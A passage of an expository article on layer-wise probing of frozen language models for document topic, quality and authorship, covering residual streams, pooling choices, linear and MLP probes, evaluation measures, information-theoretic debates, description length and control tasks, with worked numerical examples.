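# Layer-wise probing of language models for topic, document quality and authorship

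## Hidden states, layers and probes

Layer-wise probing tests which properties of a text can be predicted from a language model's internal activations, and at what depth in the model. A probe is a small classifier that takes a vector the language model computed while processing a text and predicts a label for that text, such as its topic. Training adjusts the probe but not the language model, which is described as "frozen". Researchers train one probe per layer and plot its performance against depth. The resulting layer curve shows where in the model the property is decodable, meaning that this kind of probe can predict it on texts outside its training data.

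Much of the early probing work on language concerned single sentences. Topic, quality and authorship are properties of whole documents, so probing for them takes some additional steps. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) fitted probes for all three to a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The labels were 20 topics and three grades of educational quality for web pages, and 13 authors for Guardian newspaper articles.

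### Origins

Layer-by-layer probing comes from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of trained image networks. They compared the probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, an image classification network, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, rising only once, by one percentage point. The training objective did not require the middle layers to make the categories easy for a linear classifier to separate.

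The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), by Barez, Wu and colleagues, traces the spread of probing in language research to papers from 2015 to 2018 on word classes, sentence length and similar properties. *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (2018), by Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, introduced a benchmark of ten probing tasks, from counting a sentence's words to naming the tense of its main verb. Each task had 100,000 training sentences, separate validation and test sets, and equal numbers of examples in each class. The paper also reports deliberately crude baselines, including a classifier given only the sentence's length. The tense task used different verbs in its training and test sets, so that a probe could not succeed by memorising particular verbs.

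Those sentence encoders produced one vector per sentence. A modern language model produces thousands of vectors for a single page.

### From a text to hidden states

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each one, where $d is typically several thousand in large models. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which then pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector for each token, called a hidden state. The model that Fan and colleagues probed has 16 layers, so a text of 100 tokens yields 1,600 hidden states, not counting the 100 vectors from the initial lookup.

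Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network). Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer of the usual kind of language model computes

$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1},\dots,h_{\ell-1,t})$$

$$h_{\ell,t} = h'_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_{\ell,t})$$

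Both lines add to the existing vector. The hidden state after layer $\ell$ is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything that the layers up to $\ell$ have added at that position. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers and points out that information added to it stays until a later layer removes it. A probe at layer 12 can thus succeed by using information that layer 5 added and no layer in between has changed.

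The MLP processes each position separately, and positions exchange information only through attention. For each token, attention computes a set of weights over positions in the text, takes a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the token's own stream. Before the first attention step, the vector at the last position of a document reflects only the last token, which is often a full stop.

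Models that generate text are causal. They learn to predict the next token, which would be trivial if they had access to later tokens, so a mask sets the attention weights on all later positions to zero. The first token's state depends on that token alone, and only the last position's state can depend on the whole text. An encoder such as BERT has no such mask, so every position can use the text on both sides of it. *ENTP* (2024) treats the two designs as the same architecture with a different mask. In a causal model, the position a state is taken from matters a lot. In *Monkey Jump* (2026), a paper on efficient fine-tuning, linear classifiers did far better on states from late positions than on states from early ones.

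### One vector for a whole document

Documents differ in length, but a probe needs an input of fixed size, so the $T$ hidden states at a layer must be reduced to one document vector. Every way of doing this loses information.

The last token's state, $h_{\ell,T}$, is the natural choice in a causal model because only that position has access to the whole text. But that vector is also used to predict the next token, and it lacks any information from earlier positions that attention did not copy forward. The mean over all tokens, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_{\ell,t}$, includes information from every position but discards which position it came from. It also dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry, and *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) objects that in a causal model most of the averaged states had access to only part of the text. Some researchers instead take the maximum of each coordinate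 over the tokens, which preserves strong local signals but also outliers.

Experiments have not shown whether the last token or the mean over tokens is better for probing. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two in three models using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the truthfulness of answers, the last token was ahead by 0.007 to 0.016. For the sentiment of Yelp reviews, the mean was ahead by 0.006 to 0.015, though none of those differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker guess that sentiment is spread over the whole review. Extrapolating from this, topic and style are presumably spread out too, which would make the mean a reasonable choice for them.

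The choice between averaging hidden states over tokens and using only the last token's matters more when a probe measures how much of a property a text contains. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested both on ten-sentence paragraphs built from company reports and news, with zero to ten sentences about the environment. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the number of environmental sentences was 0.90 to 0.93 with the mean and 0.70 to 0.80 with the last token. On single sentences from the same source, the last token worked better.

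Fan and colleagues used a truncated version of the last-token method. Their document vector is the hidden state at the 100th token, or at the final token if the document is shorter. A hundred tokens is roughly 75 English words, so the probe has access to an opening paragraph at most. In a causal model, the state at position 100 does not depend on later tokens. The method therefore discards nearly all of a long document, but it also prevents the probe from using differences in length among documents longer than 100 tokens to predict their labels.

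### The linear probe

Suppose there are $N$ labelled documents and $K$ classes, and fix a layer. Let $h$ be the document vector at that layer. A linear probe gives each class $k$ a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$, computes the weighted sum $w_k \cdot h + b_k$ for every class, and turns the sums into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}$$

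With two classes this reduces to logistic regression, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The boundary between two classes is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \alpha \sum_{k} \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the true class of document $i$. The first term is small when the probe gives the true classes high probability. The second is the L2 penalty, which holds the weights down, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, used the two-class form of this objective on last-token states. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio note, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

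The penalty matters because probes have many weights and are trained on few documents. With 20 topics and vectors of 2,048 coordinates, a linear probe has 20 × 2,049 = 40,980 parameters. Fan and colleagues had 18,000 training documents for topic and only about 1,500 for authorship.

Researchers usually standardise the document vectors first, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, the penalty falls hardest on coordinates with a small range, because they need large weights to affect the prediction. Scales also differ between models. Sadeghi and Becker report that the average within-class variance per coordinate is about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, so the same $\alpha$ would have quite different effects in the two.

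The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Run every document through the frozen model once and store its document vector at each layer.
2. Split the documents into a training set, a development set and a test set.
3. At each layer, compute the means and standard deviations on the training set only, and fit a probe for several values of $\alpha$.
4. Keep the $\alpha$ that does best on the development set, and score that probe on the test set.

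Researchers who report a single best layer should choose it on the development set too, as Wang and colleagues did, because picking the highest of 16 or 32 test scores overstates how well the probe performs. When data are scarce, cross-validation can replace the fixed split. It divides the documents into, say, five parts and tests on each part in turn, using a probe fitted on the other four.

Some labels are numbers. A quality score from 0 to 5 is an example, and for these the usual linear probe is ridge regression, which minimises

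$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

If $X$ is the matrix with one centred document vector per row and $y$ is the column of centred scores, the solution is $w = (X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1} X^\top y$. The term $\alpha I$ guarantees that the inverse exists even when there are more coordinates than documents. Regression uses the order of the scores, whereas in a classifier trained on grades 3, 4 and 5 as separate classes, as in Fan and colleagues' quality task, mistaking a 5 for a 3 counts as no worse than mistaking it for a 4.

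### MLP probes

An MLP probe puts one or more non-linear steps before the softmax, so the boundaries between its classes can curve. With a single hidden layer, it computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + c)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then applies the softmax formula to $z$ instead of $h$. *Beyond URLs* uses three-layer MLP probes, so we cannot infer directly from its results what a linear probe would find.

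The performance gap between a linear probe and an MLP can be negligible or very large. For identifying a text's language, *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports an average gap between linear and MLP probes of less than one percentage point. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a tiny transformer on modular division, with an MLP as its output stage. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%.

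Ordinary language models have a linear output stage, and Saurez and colleagues argue that any feature this stage reads must therefore be in a form that a linear probe can find. The argument seems sound, but it covers only features that some linear part of the model reads, and whether authorship is one of them is an empirical question. An MLP probe doesn't need features to be in linear form, but the more a probe can compute for itself, the less we can infer about the hidden states from its success. This is one reason why probe accuracy doesn't measure how much information the hidden states contain.

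### Measures of performance

Accuracy is the share of test documents that the probe labels correctly. It means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing. With $K$ classes of equal size, random guessing has an expected accuracy of $1/K$, which is 5% for 20 topics and 33% for three quality grades. With classes of unequal size, the better comparison is the share of documents in the largest class. If 90% of documents are of low quality, a probe that always predicts "low" is 90% accurate.

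For two-class tasks, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that the probe scores a random document from the positive class higher than a random document from the negative class, with ties counting half. It needs no threshold, and its chance level is 0.5 regardless of class balance. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment probes had an AUC of 0.915 at layer 4, 0.980 at layer 14 and 0.964 at layer 28, which is a typical-looking layer curve.

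For numerical scores, the measure is R-squared, $R^2 = 1 - \sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 / \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2$, where $y_i$ is the actual score, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the mean score. A perfect probe has an $R^2$ of 1, and one that always predicts the mean has an $R^2$ of 0. On held-out documents, $R^2$ can be negative if the probe does worse than always predicting the mean.

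The last measure, $d'$ ("d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory. It is the distance between the average probe scores of two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class: $d' = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)/\sigma$. If both classes' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, then AUC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $d'$ of 1 then corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and a $d'$ of 2 to 0.92. The authorship probes of Fan and colleagues reach 100% accuracy in the later layers. Accuracy can't rise beyond that, but $d'$ can still increase as the classes move further apart.

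### A worked example

Take six invented documents, three about cooking and three about astronomy, and a model whose hidden states have only two coordinates, $h_1$ and $h_2$.

| Document | Topic | State at layer 3 | State at layer 9 | $h_1 - h_2$ at layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cooking | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| B | cooking | (−1, −1) | (4, 2) | 2 |
| C | cooking | (2, 2) | (5, 2) | 3 |
| D | astronomy | (1, −1) | (1, 2) | −1 |
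| E | astronomy | (−1, 1) | (2, 4) | −2 |
| F | astronomy | (2, −2) | (2, 5) | −3 |

At layer 9 the line $h_1 = h_2$ separates the topics. A logistic probe with $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$ gives document A a probability of $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ of being about cooking, and document C 0.95. The probe labels all six documents correctly, and its AUC is 1. The average scores are 2 and −2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, so $d' = 4$. Neither coordinate is enough alone, since A, E and F all have $h_1 = 2$. Doubling $w$ raises A's probability to 0.88, and doubling it again raises the probability further, so without a penalty the weights would grow forever.

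No line separates the cooking documents from the astronomy documents at layer 3. The point (0, 0) lies halfway between A and B, which are about cooking, and also halfway between D and E, which are about astronomy. A line with A and B on one side and D and E on the other would need (0, 0) to be on both sides, which is impossible. A linear probe can therefore classify at most five of the six documents correctly, for instance by answering "cooking" whenever $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1, which gets B wrong. With $h_1 + h_2$ as the score, the cooking document scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs of one cooking and one astronomy document, so the AUC is 0.67, and $d'$ is about 0.6.

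An MLP probe can classify every document correctly at layer 3. Two hidden units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1)$, add up to 0 for every cooking document and to at least 2 for every astronomy document. On the same hidden states, the linear probe's layer curve therefore rises from five to six correct while the MLP probe's curve is flat.

All of these scores come from the documents used to find the boundary. In a real model, such scores would not be evidence that the hidden states encode topic. A flat surface can always split six points in general position in a space of five or more dimensions, however they are labelled. With thousands of coordinates, the same holds for thousands of documents, so only the score on held-out documents is informative.

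## What probe accuracy measures

At layer 3 of the worked example with six documents, an MLP probe could separate the topics, but a linear probe could not. The hidden states there contained everything needed to tell cooking from astronomy, because no cooking document shared a vector with an astronomy document. A representation can therefore contain information about a property that a limited classifier cannot extract. Probe accuracy is direct evidence of how well the classifier can extract the information. Since 2020, researchers have disputed whether it is also a useful measure of how much information the representation contains.

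### The information-theoretic argument

The standard measure of content is mutual information. Let $X$ be a text, $Y$ its label and $R$ the representation that a probe receives. The uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the text is its entropy, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$, measured in bits. For 20 equally common topics it is $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits. Mutual information is the average reduction in this uncertainty from knowing $R$:

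$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used this quantity to cast doubt on probing as a whole. They studied grammatical labels in BERT, but their argument applies to any label. It has four premises.

1. Probing is an attempt to estimate the mutual information between a representation and a label.
2. The language model computes the representation from the text alone, with no randomness and no access to the label.
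3. No such computation can increase the information about the label. This is the data processing inequality, $I(Y;R) \le I(Y;X)$.
4. Different texts have different representations. The text is then recoverable from the representation in principle, so $R$ has no less information about the label than $X$ has.

It follows that $I(Y;R) = I(Y;X)$. We know before training any probe that the representation $R$ contains exactly as much information about the label $Y$ (topic, quality or authorship) as the text $X$ does. A perfect probe would measure how well the text determines the label, which is a fact about language, not the model.

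The argument also has a consequence for the choice of probe. A real probe $q$ gives only a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(Y;R) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R)$$

Here $H_q(Y \mid R)$ is the probe's cross-entropy, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it assigns to the true label. If a topic probe has a cross-entropy of 1.2 bits, the representation has at least 4.32 − 1.2 = 3.12 bits of information about topic. A better probe tightens the bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and finding the property in the representation.

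The inequality also applies from layer to layer, because the model computes all the hidden states at one layer from all the hidden states at the layer before. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) writes out the proof for a deterministic model, for information about which features belong to which object. If $R_\ell$ stands for the hidden states at every position after layer $\ell$, then

$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;R_1) \ge I(Y;R_2) \ge \dots \ge I(Y;R_L)$$

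When a layer curve rises from 60% to 90%, then, the network has not created information about the label in between.

The data processing inequality is a theorem, and a frozen model normally computes its hidden states without randomness. The argument can therefore be challenged only on its assumption that each input has a unique representation and on its choice of mutual information as the quantity to estimate.

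### Information at a single position

The chain of inequalities compares all the hidden states at one layer with all those at the next. Document probes usually get much less, often only the last token's state. Suppose there are only two texts, "stars ." and "soup .", equally common and with different topics. Before the first layer, the vector for the full stop is the same in both, so it has no information about the topic. The vectors at the two positions together have 1 bit. Attention can then copy information from the first position to the second, after which the full stop's state may have the whole bit. The total is still 1 bit, so the inequality holds. A layer curve for the last token can therefore rise because attention has moved information there.

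The mean over tokens can gain information too. The mean of the initial vectors is the same no matter how we shuffle the words. Later layers can add information about word order to the individual states, and some of it may remain after averaging.

This exception is narrow, at least in the strict sense of information. Pimentel and colleagues extend their uniqueness assumption to the vector of a single token, because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for causal models. With probability one over the random starting weights, two different prompts never have the same last-token state at the final layer, and training by gradient descent preserves this. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, and someone could still deliberately build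 a model in which two prompts share a state.

They also tested real models for collisions, meaning pairs of prompts whose last-token states are less than 0.000001 apart. They compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found no collisions at any layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. So the last token's state already identified the prompt after one layer of attention, at least among those 100,000. The last position clearly lacks this information only before the first layer.

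The growth in distances still affects probe accuracy. Two documents that differ by 0.001 are distinct, but a classifier trained on a few thousand examples may be unable to use so small a difference. When the curve at the last token keeps rising after the first layers, attention and the MLPs have probably made the signal there stronger or simpler, since some trace of it was present from the start.

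Recovering the text from hidden states also takes far more than a classifier. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm works through a prompt from left to right, running the model on candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. The algorithm needs the model and the states at all positions, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes the difficulty as computational, since only one text produces the given states.

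Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that probes do not fail because information is missing. If that is right, a successful probe does not show that the information is present either, because we already knew that it was. Layers can still differ in how easy the information is to extract.

### Usable information

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) answers Pimentel and colleagues with the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted and decrypted versions have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information ignores how much computation it takes to get from one to the other, yet the decrypted version is obviously more useful. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that mutual information is the wrong thing for probing to measure, whereas Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that probing itself might not be well grounded. The two positions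 are closer than they sound, since Pimentel and colleagues had also urged the field to define ease of extraction.

A definition already existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the classifier to a family $\mathcal{V}$, for instance all linear probes, and define

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\right]$$

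$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that classifier $f$ gives to the true label, and the infimum is the lowest cross-entropy that classifiers in the family can reach or approach. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity for classifiers that receive no input. The family must include classifiers that ignore their input, as a linear probe does when all its weights are zero. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If it contains linear regressions with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to $R^2$ times the variance of the scores. The $R^2$ of a linear probe for quality is therefore a form of usable information.

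The six documents show the difference. If they are the whole population, the topic has an entropy of 1 bit. At layer 9 a line separates the topics, so a linear probe's cross-entropy approaches 0 as its weights grow, and the linearly usable information is 1 bit. At layer 3 the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy uses only $h_2$, with a weight of about 0.76. Its cross-entropy is 0.83 bits, so the linearly usable information is 0.17 bits. This probe labels four documents correctly; the most accurate linear probe labels five correctly but has a higher cross-entropy. For MLP probes, usable information is 1 bit at both layers, the same as the mutual information.

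Computation can create usable information, as decryption does, so the data processing inequality does not hold for it. A curve that rises across layers can therefore be read as later layers putting the property into a form that this family of classifiers can use better. Later layers can also make the property harder for these classifiers to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly non-linear code can have high total information about a label but little usable information.

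Usable information can also show what a layer adds to a baseline $B$, such as the initial word vectors. Hewitt and colleagues fit one probe to the baseline alone and another to the baseline and the layer's states together, and take the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R)$$

They applied this to parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word vectors. Subtracting the baseline's score gives 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while the conditional measure gives 0.22 and 0.20. So half of the apparent decline came from information that the word vectors already supplied and that the second layer had made less accessible.

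These quantities are defined for a whole population, but a researcher has to estimate them from a sample. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error. The bound is larger for richer families and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of documents, so four times as many documents roughly halve it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes the amount of data part of the definition of information, and the data processing inequality fails in that framework too.

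### Description length

A property is also easier to extract if a probe needs few examples to learn it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines this with the probe's final quality in one number. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations of $n$ documents, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With $K$ classes and no probe, she needs $n \log_2 K$ bits. With a good probe she needs fewer, since a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. But Bob needs the probe as well, so the total must include the bits needed to give it to him.

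The online code includes this cost indirectly. Alice sends the labels of the first block, $B_1$, without a probe. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue through the last block, $B_S$. The total length is

$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \sum_{j \in B_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{s-1}(y_j \mid r_j)}$$

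where $|B_1|$ is the number of documents in the first block, $p_{s-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_s$, and $y_j$ and $r_j$ are the label and the representation of document $j$.

This example compares two layers of an invented model using 16 documents on two topics. The documents are divided into blocks that end at documents 2, 4, 8 and 16. To keep the sums short, we assume that the probe gives every true label in a block the same probability.

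| Documents sent | Probe trained on | Probability at layer 5 | Bits at layer 5 | Probability at layer 12 | Bits at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | nothing | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 2 documents | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 5–8 | 4 documents | 0.60 | 2.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 9–16 | 8 documents | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Total | | | 7.54 | | 3.84 |

For example, the entry for documents 5–8 at layer 5 is $4 \times -\log_2 0.6 = 2.95$. Without a probe, the labels would take 16 bits. By the last block, the two layers' probes are equally good, and both are 100% accurate on that block. But the code for layer 5 is almost twice as long, because its probe needed more examples. If a probe trained on all 16 documents still gave each true label a probability of 0.95, the labels alone would take 1.18 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the rest of each layer's code as the bits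 needed to describe the probe, which here is 6.36 bits at layer 5 and 2.66 at layer 12.

Their variational code includes the cost of the probe's weights explicitly. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution and minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p_w(y_j \mid r_j)}\right]$$

where $w$ stands for the probe's weights, $\alpha$ is the distribution over them that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the one that training produces. The first term is the price of sending the probe, and the second is the price of the labels. In practice the online code is easier, since it only requires training an ordinary probe on growing subsets of the data.

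Voita and Titov tested both codes on parts of speech in ELMo. At the word-vector layer, an MLP probe was 93.7% accurate on the real labels and 96.3% accurate on labels assigned to words at random, so by accuracy the representation seemed to encode the random labels better. The online code gave the expected order, with 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings, this comparison came out wrong in eight when measured by accuracy and in none when measured by description length. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's two upper layers also changed with the random seed, while their code lengths remained clearly different.

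Description length seems particularly suitable where accuracy has reached its ceiling, as it has in the later layers for the 13 Guardian authors, but it still requires choosing a kind of probe. Hewitt and colleagues regard it as complementary to usable information, which measures how well the best probe in a family of probes predicts the label, however much data it takes to find that probe. Description length also takes the amount of data into account.

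### Linear or more powerful probes

The usual argument for linear probes is that they can do little themselves, so their success must be due to the representation. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives this reason and adds that MLP probes raised accuracy in a preliminary test without changing any conclusion. Pimentel and colleagues object that a restricted probe only gives a looser bound on mutual information. They also point out that the number of layers in a probe is a poor measure of how hard the extraction is, because a wide enough MLP with one hidden layer can represent practically any function.

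Much of this dispute goes away if the aim is to measure usable information. The family of probes is then a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property, as Hewitt and colleagues put it, and different families test different hypotheses. The choice of family can change how accuracy varies across layers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear and MLP probes on 25 models to identify the dictionary form of a word ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection. For the dictionary form, linear accuracy fell with depth, in one model from 0.9 to 0.3, while MLP accuracy fell less. For inflection, both kinds of probe stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at nearly every layer. Part of the linear decline for the dictionary form comes from a change to a less linear encoding, which someone with only the linear results could mistake for later layers discarding the identity of words.

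Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, take a position in between. If two models always produce the same output scores and both have a linear output stage, their final hidden states can differ only by an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift). Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes should not depend on which of these equivalent coordinate systems a model uses. They also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, which limits its capacity. They prove that the only nontrivial families that satisfy both conditions consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the family of degree 1.

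A probe of degree 2 can also use products of coordinates. In the worked example, the product $h_1 h_2$ is positive for every cooking document at layer 3 and negative for every astronomy document, so a quadratic probe separates them perfectly. On a task about agreement between tokens, Lee and Kondor's quadratic probes raised AUC by 0.168 to 0.200 over linear ones across several sizes of the Pythia model. A full quadratic probe on 2,048 coordinates has about 2.1 million parameters per class, so Lee and Kondor use a compressed form.

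The theorem is a weaker argument against MLP probes than it may seem. An MLP of fixed width can also absorb an affine change of coordinates in its first layer. It fails only the requirement that the sum of two probes in the family also be in the family, which seems more a mathematical convenience than a principle about probing. The symmetry also applies only to the final layer, while layer curves mostly concern the other layers. For a layer curve, fitting both a linear and an MLP probe at each layer and reporting the gap between them is more informative.

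### Why linear probes work at all

Transformers are highly non-linear, so the success of linear probes needs an explanation. Saurez and colleagues derive it from the architecture. The output stage reads the residual stream through a matrix $W$, and so does the part of an attention head that determines which information to copy. Suppose that some weighted sum $\phi$ of the entries of $Wh$ gives the value of a feature. Then

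$$\phi^\top W h = (W^\top \phi)^\top h$$

so the vector $W^\top \phi$ is itself a linear probe for that feature. Two hidden states with the same value on it can differ only in directions to which it is blind.

The argument covers only features that a linear part of the model can decode, so its premises already contain much of its conclusion. Saurez and colleagues also argue that many features would meet this condition, because a vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden state has coordinates. Tokens must therefore share directions, and the efficient way to do so is by common attributes. Topic is plausibly one of these attributes, because it affects the probability of so many words. Features that only affect where attention goes need not be linearly decodable.

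*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) finds mixed evidence for linear representations. The strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, has clear counterexamples, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. The weaker claim that they represent some features as directions is so loose that it is hard to refute. The survey also notes that several well-known proofs cover only the last layer, though people often cite them to support claims about middle layers.

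A linear probe can read a feature that the model represents non-linearly. For example, if a model places the seven days of the week at separate points on a circle, each day lies further out than the other six in some direction, so a linear probe can identify it. The probe tests only for linear access, which *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) formally distinguishes from linear representation.

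### Low accuracy

If hidden states practically always contain the information in the text, low probe accuracy must have a cause other than missing information. One possible cause is too little training data. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's hidden states with word vectors that ignore context. In theory, the hidden states have at least as much information about a word's part of speech, since the word is recoverable from them. Yet in six of eleven languages the estimated information was no higher for BERT than for the word vectors, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. The paper attributes this to finite training sets. A simple check is to train the probe on half of the documents and then on all of them. If accuracy is higher with all of them, the low score is partly due to too little data.

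A linear probe may also perform poorly because the model encodes the property non-linearly, and the usual test for this is an MLP probe. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), linear probes performed poorly on spatial relations in the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. An MLP probe raised the paper's score at one early layer from 0.045 to 0.214, but no layer reached 0.359, the score of a linear probe given only word counts. The paper concludes that the model had lost the relation rather than encoded it non-linearly. This is too strong if "lost" means that no trace remained, since the test covers only codes that an MLP of that size can learn from that many examples. *PoolBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three language models, where concepts on which linear probes were near chance stayed near chance with an MLP.

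The label may also divide the texts differently than the model does. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate when the piece on a square was labelled black or white, but 99% accurate when it was labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

Finally, the text itself may not determine the label. By the data processing inequality, no probe can predict a label better than the best possible prediction from the full input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) uses this limit as a practical ceiling. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, and probed them for the total precision of those studies. On data of a different kind, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The lower $R^2$ doesn't show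 that the representation got worse, because the probe still covered a similar share of the range between what a simple part of the input already predicted and the ceiling, 78% before the change and 82% after it.

Garg could calculate those ceilings exactly because the data came from a known formula. For topic or quality, a researcher would have to estimate the ceiling, for example by training a strong classifier on the full text. This estimate is likely to be too low, which makes the probe look better than it is.

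## Control tasks and baselines for probes

A high probe score can be misleading. A topic probe that is 85% accurate may have memorised which websites publish on which topics, or the topic may be so obvious from the vocabulary that a classifier using word counts would do as well. Control tasks measure how accurate a probe could be through memorisation alone, and baselines measure how well a classifier can predict the labels without the trained model's hidden states.

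### The part-of-speech control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can do well by memorising each word's usual label. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which reuses their method, gives the example of a probe that learns to map "walk" to "verb" regardless of its role in the sentence.

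The control task measures how well a probe can do this kind of memorising.

1. List every distinct word in the corpus and draw one of the 45 part-of-speech labels for it at random, with the same frequencies as in the real data.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that label, whatever the context. If "stars" draws the label for past-tense verbs, it has that label in every sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same kind on the same hidden states to predict the random labels.
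4. Subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

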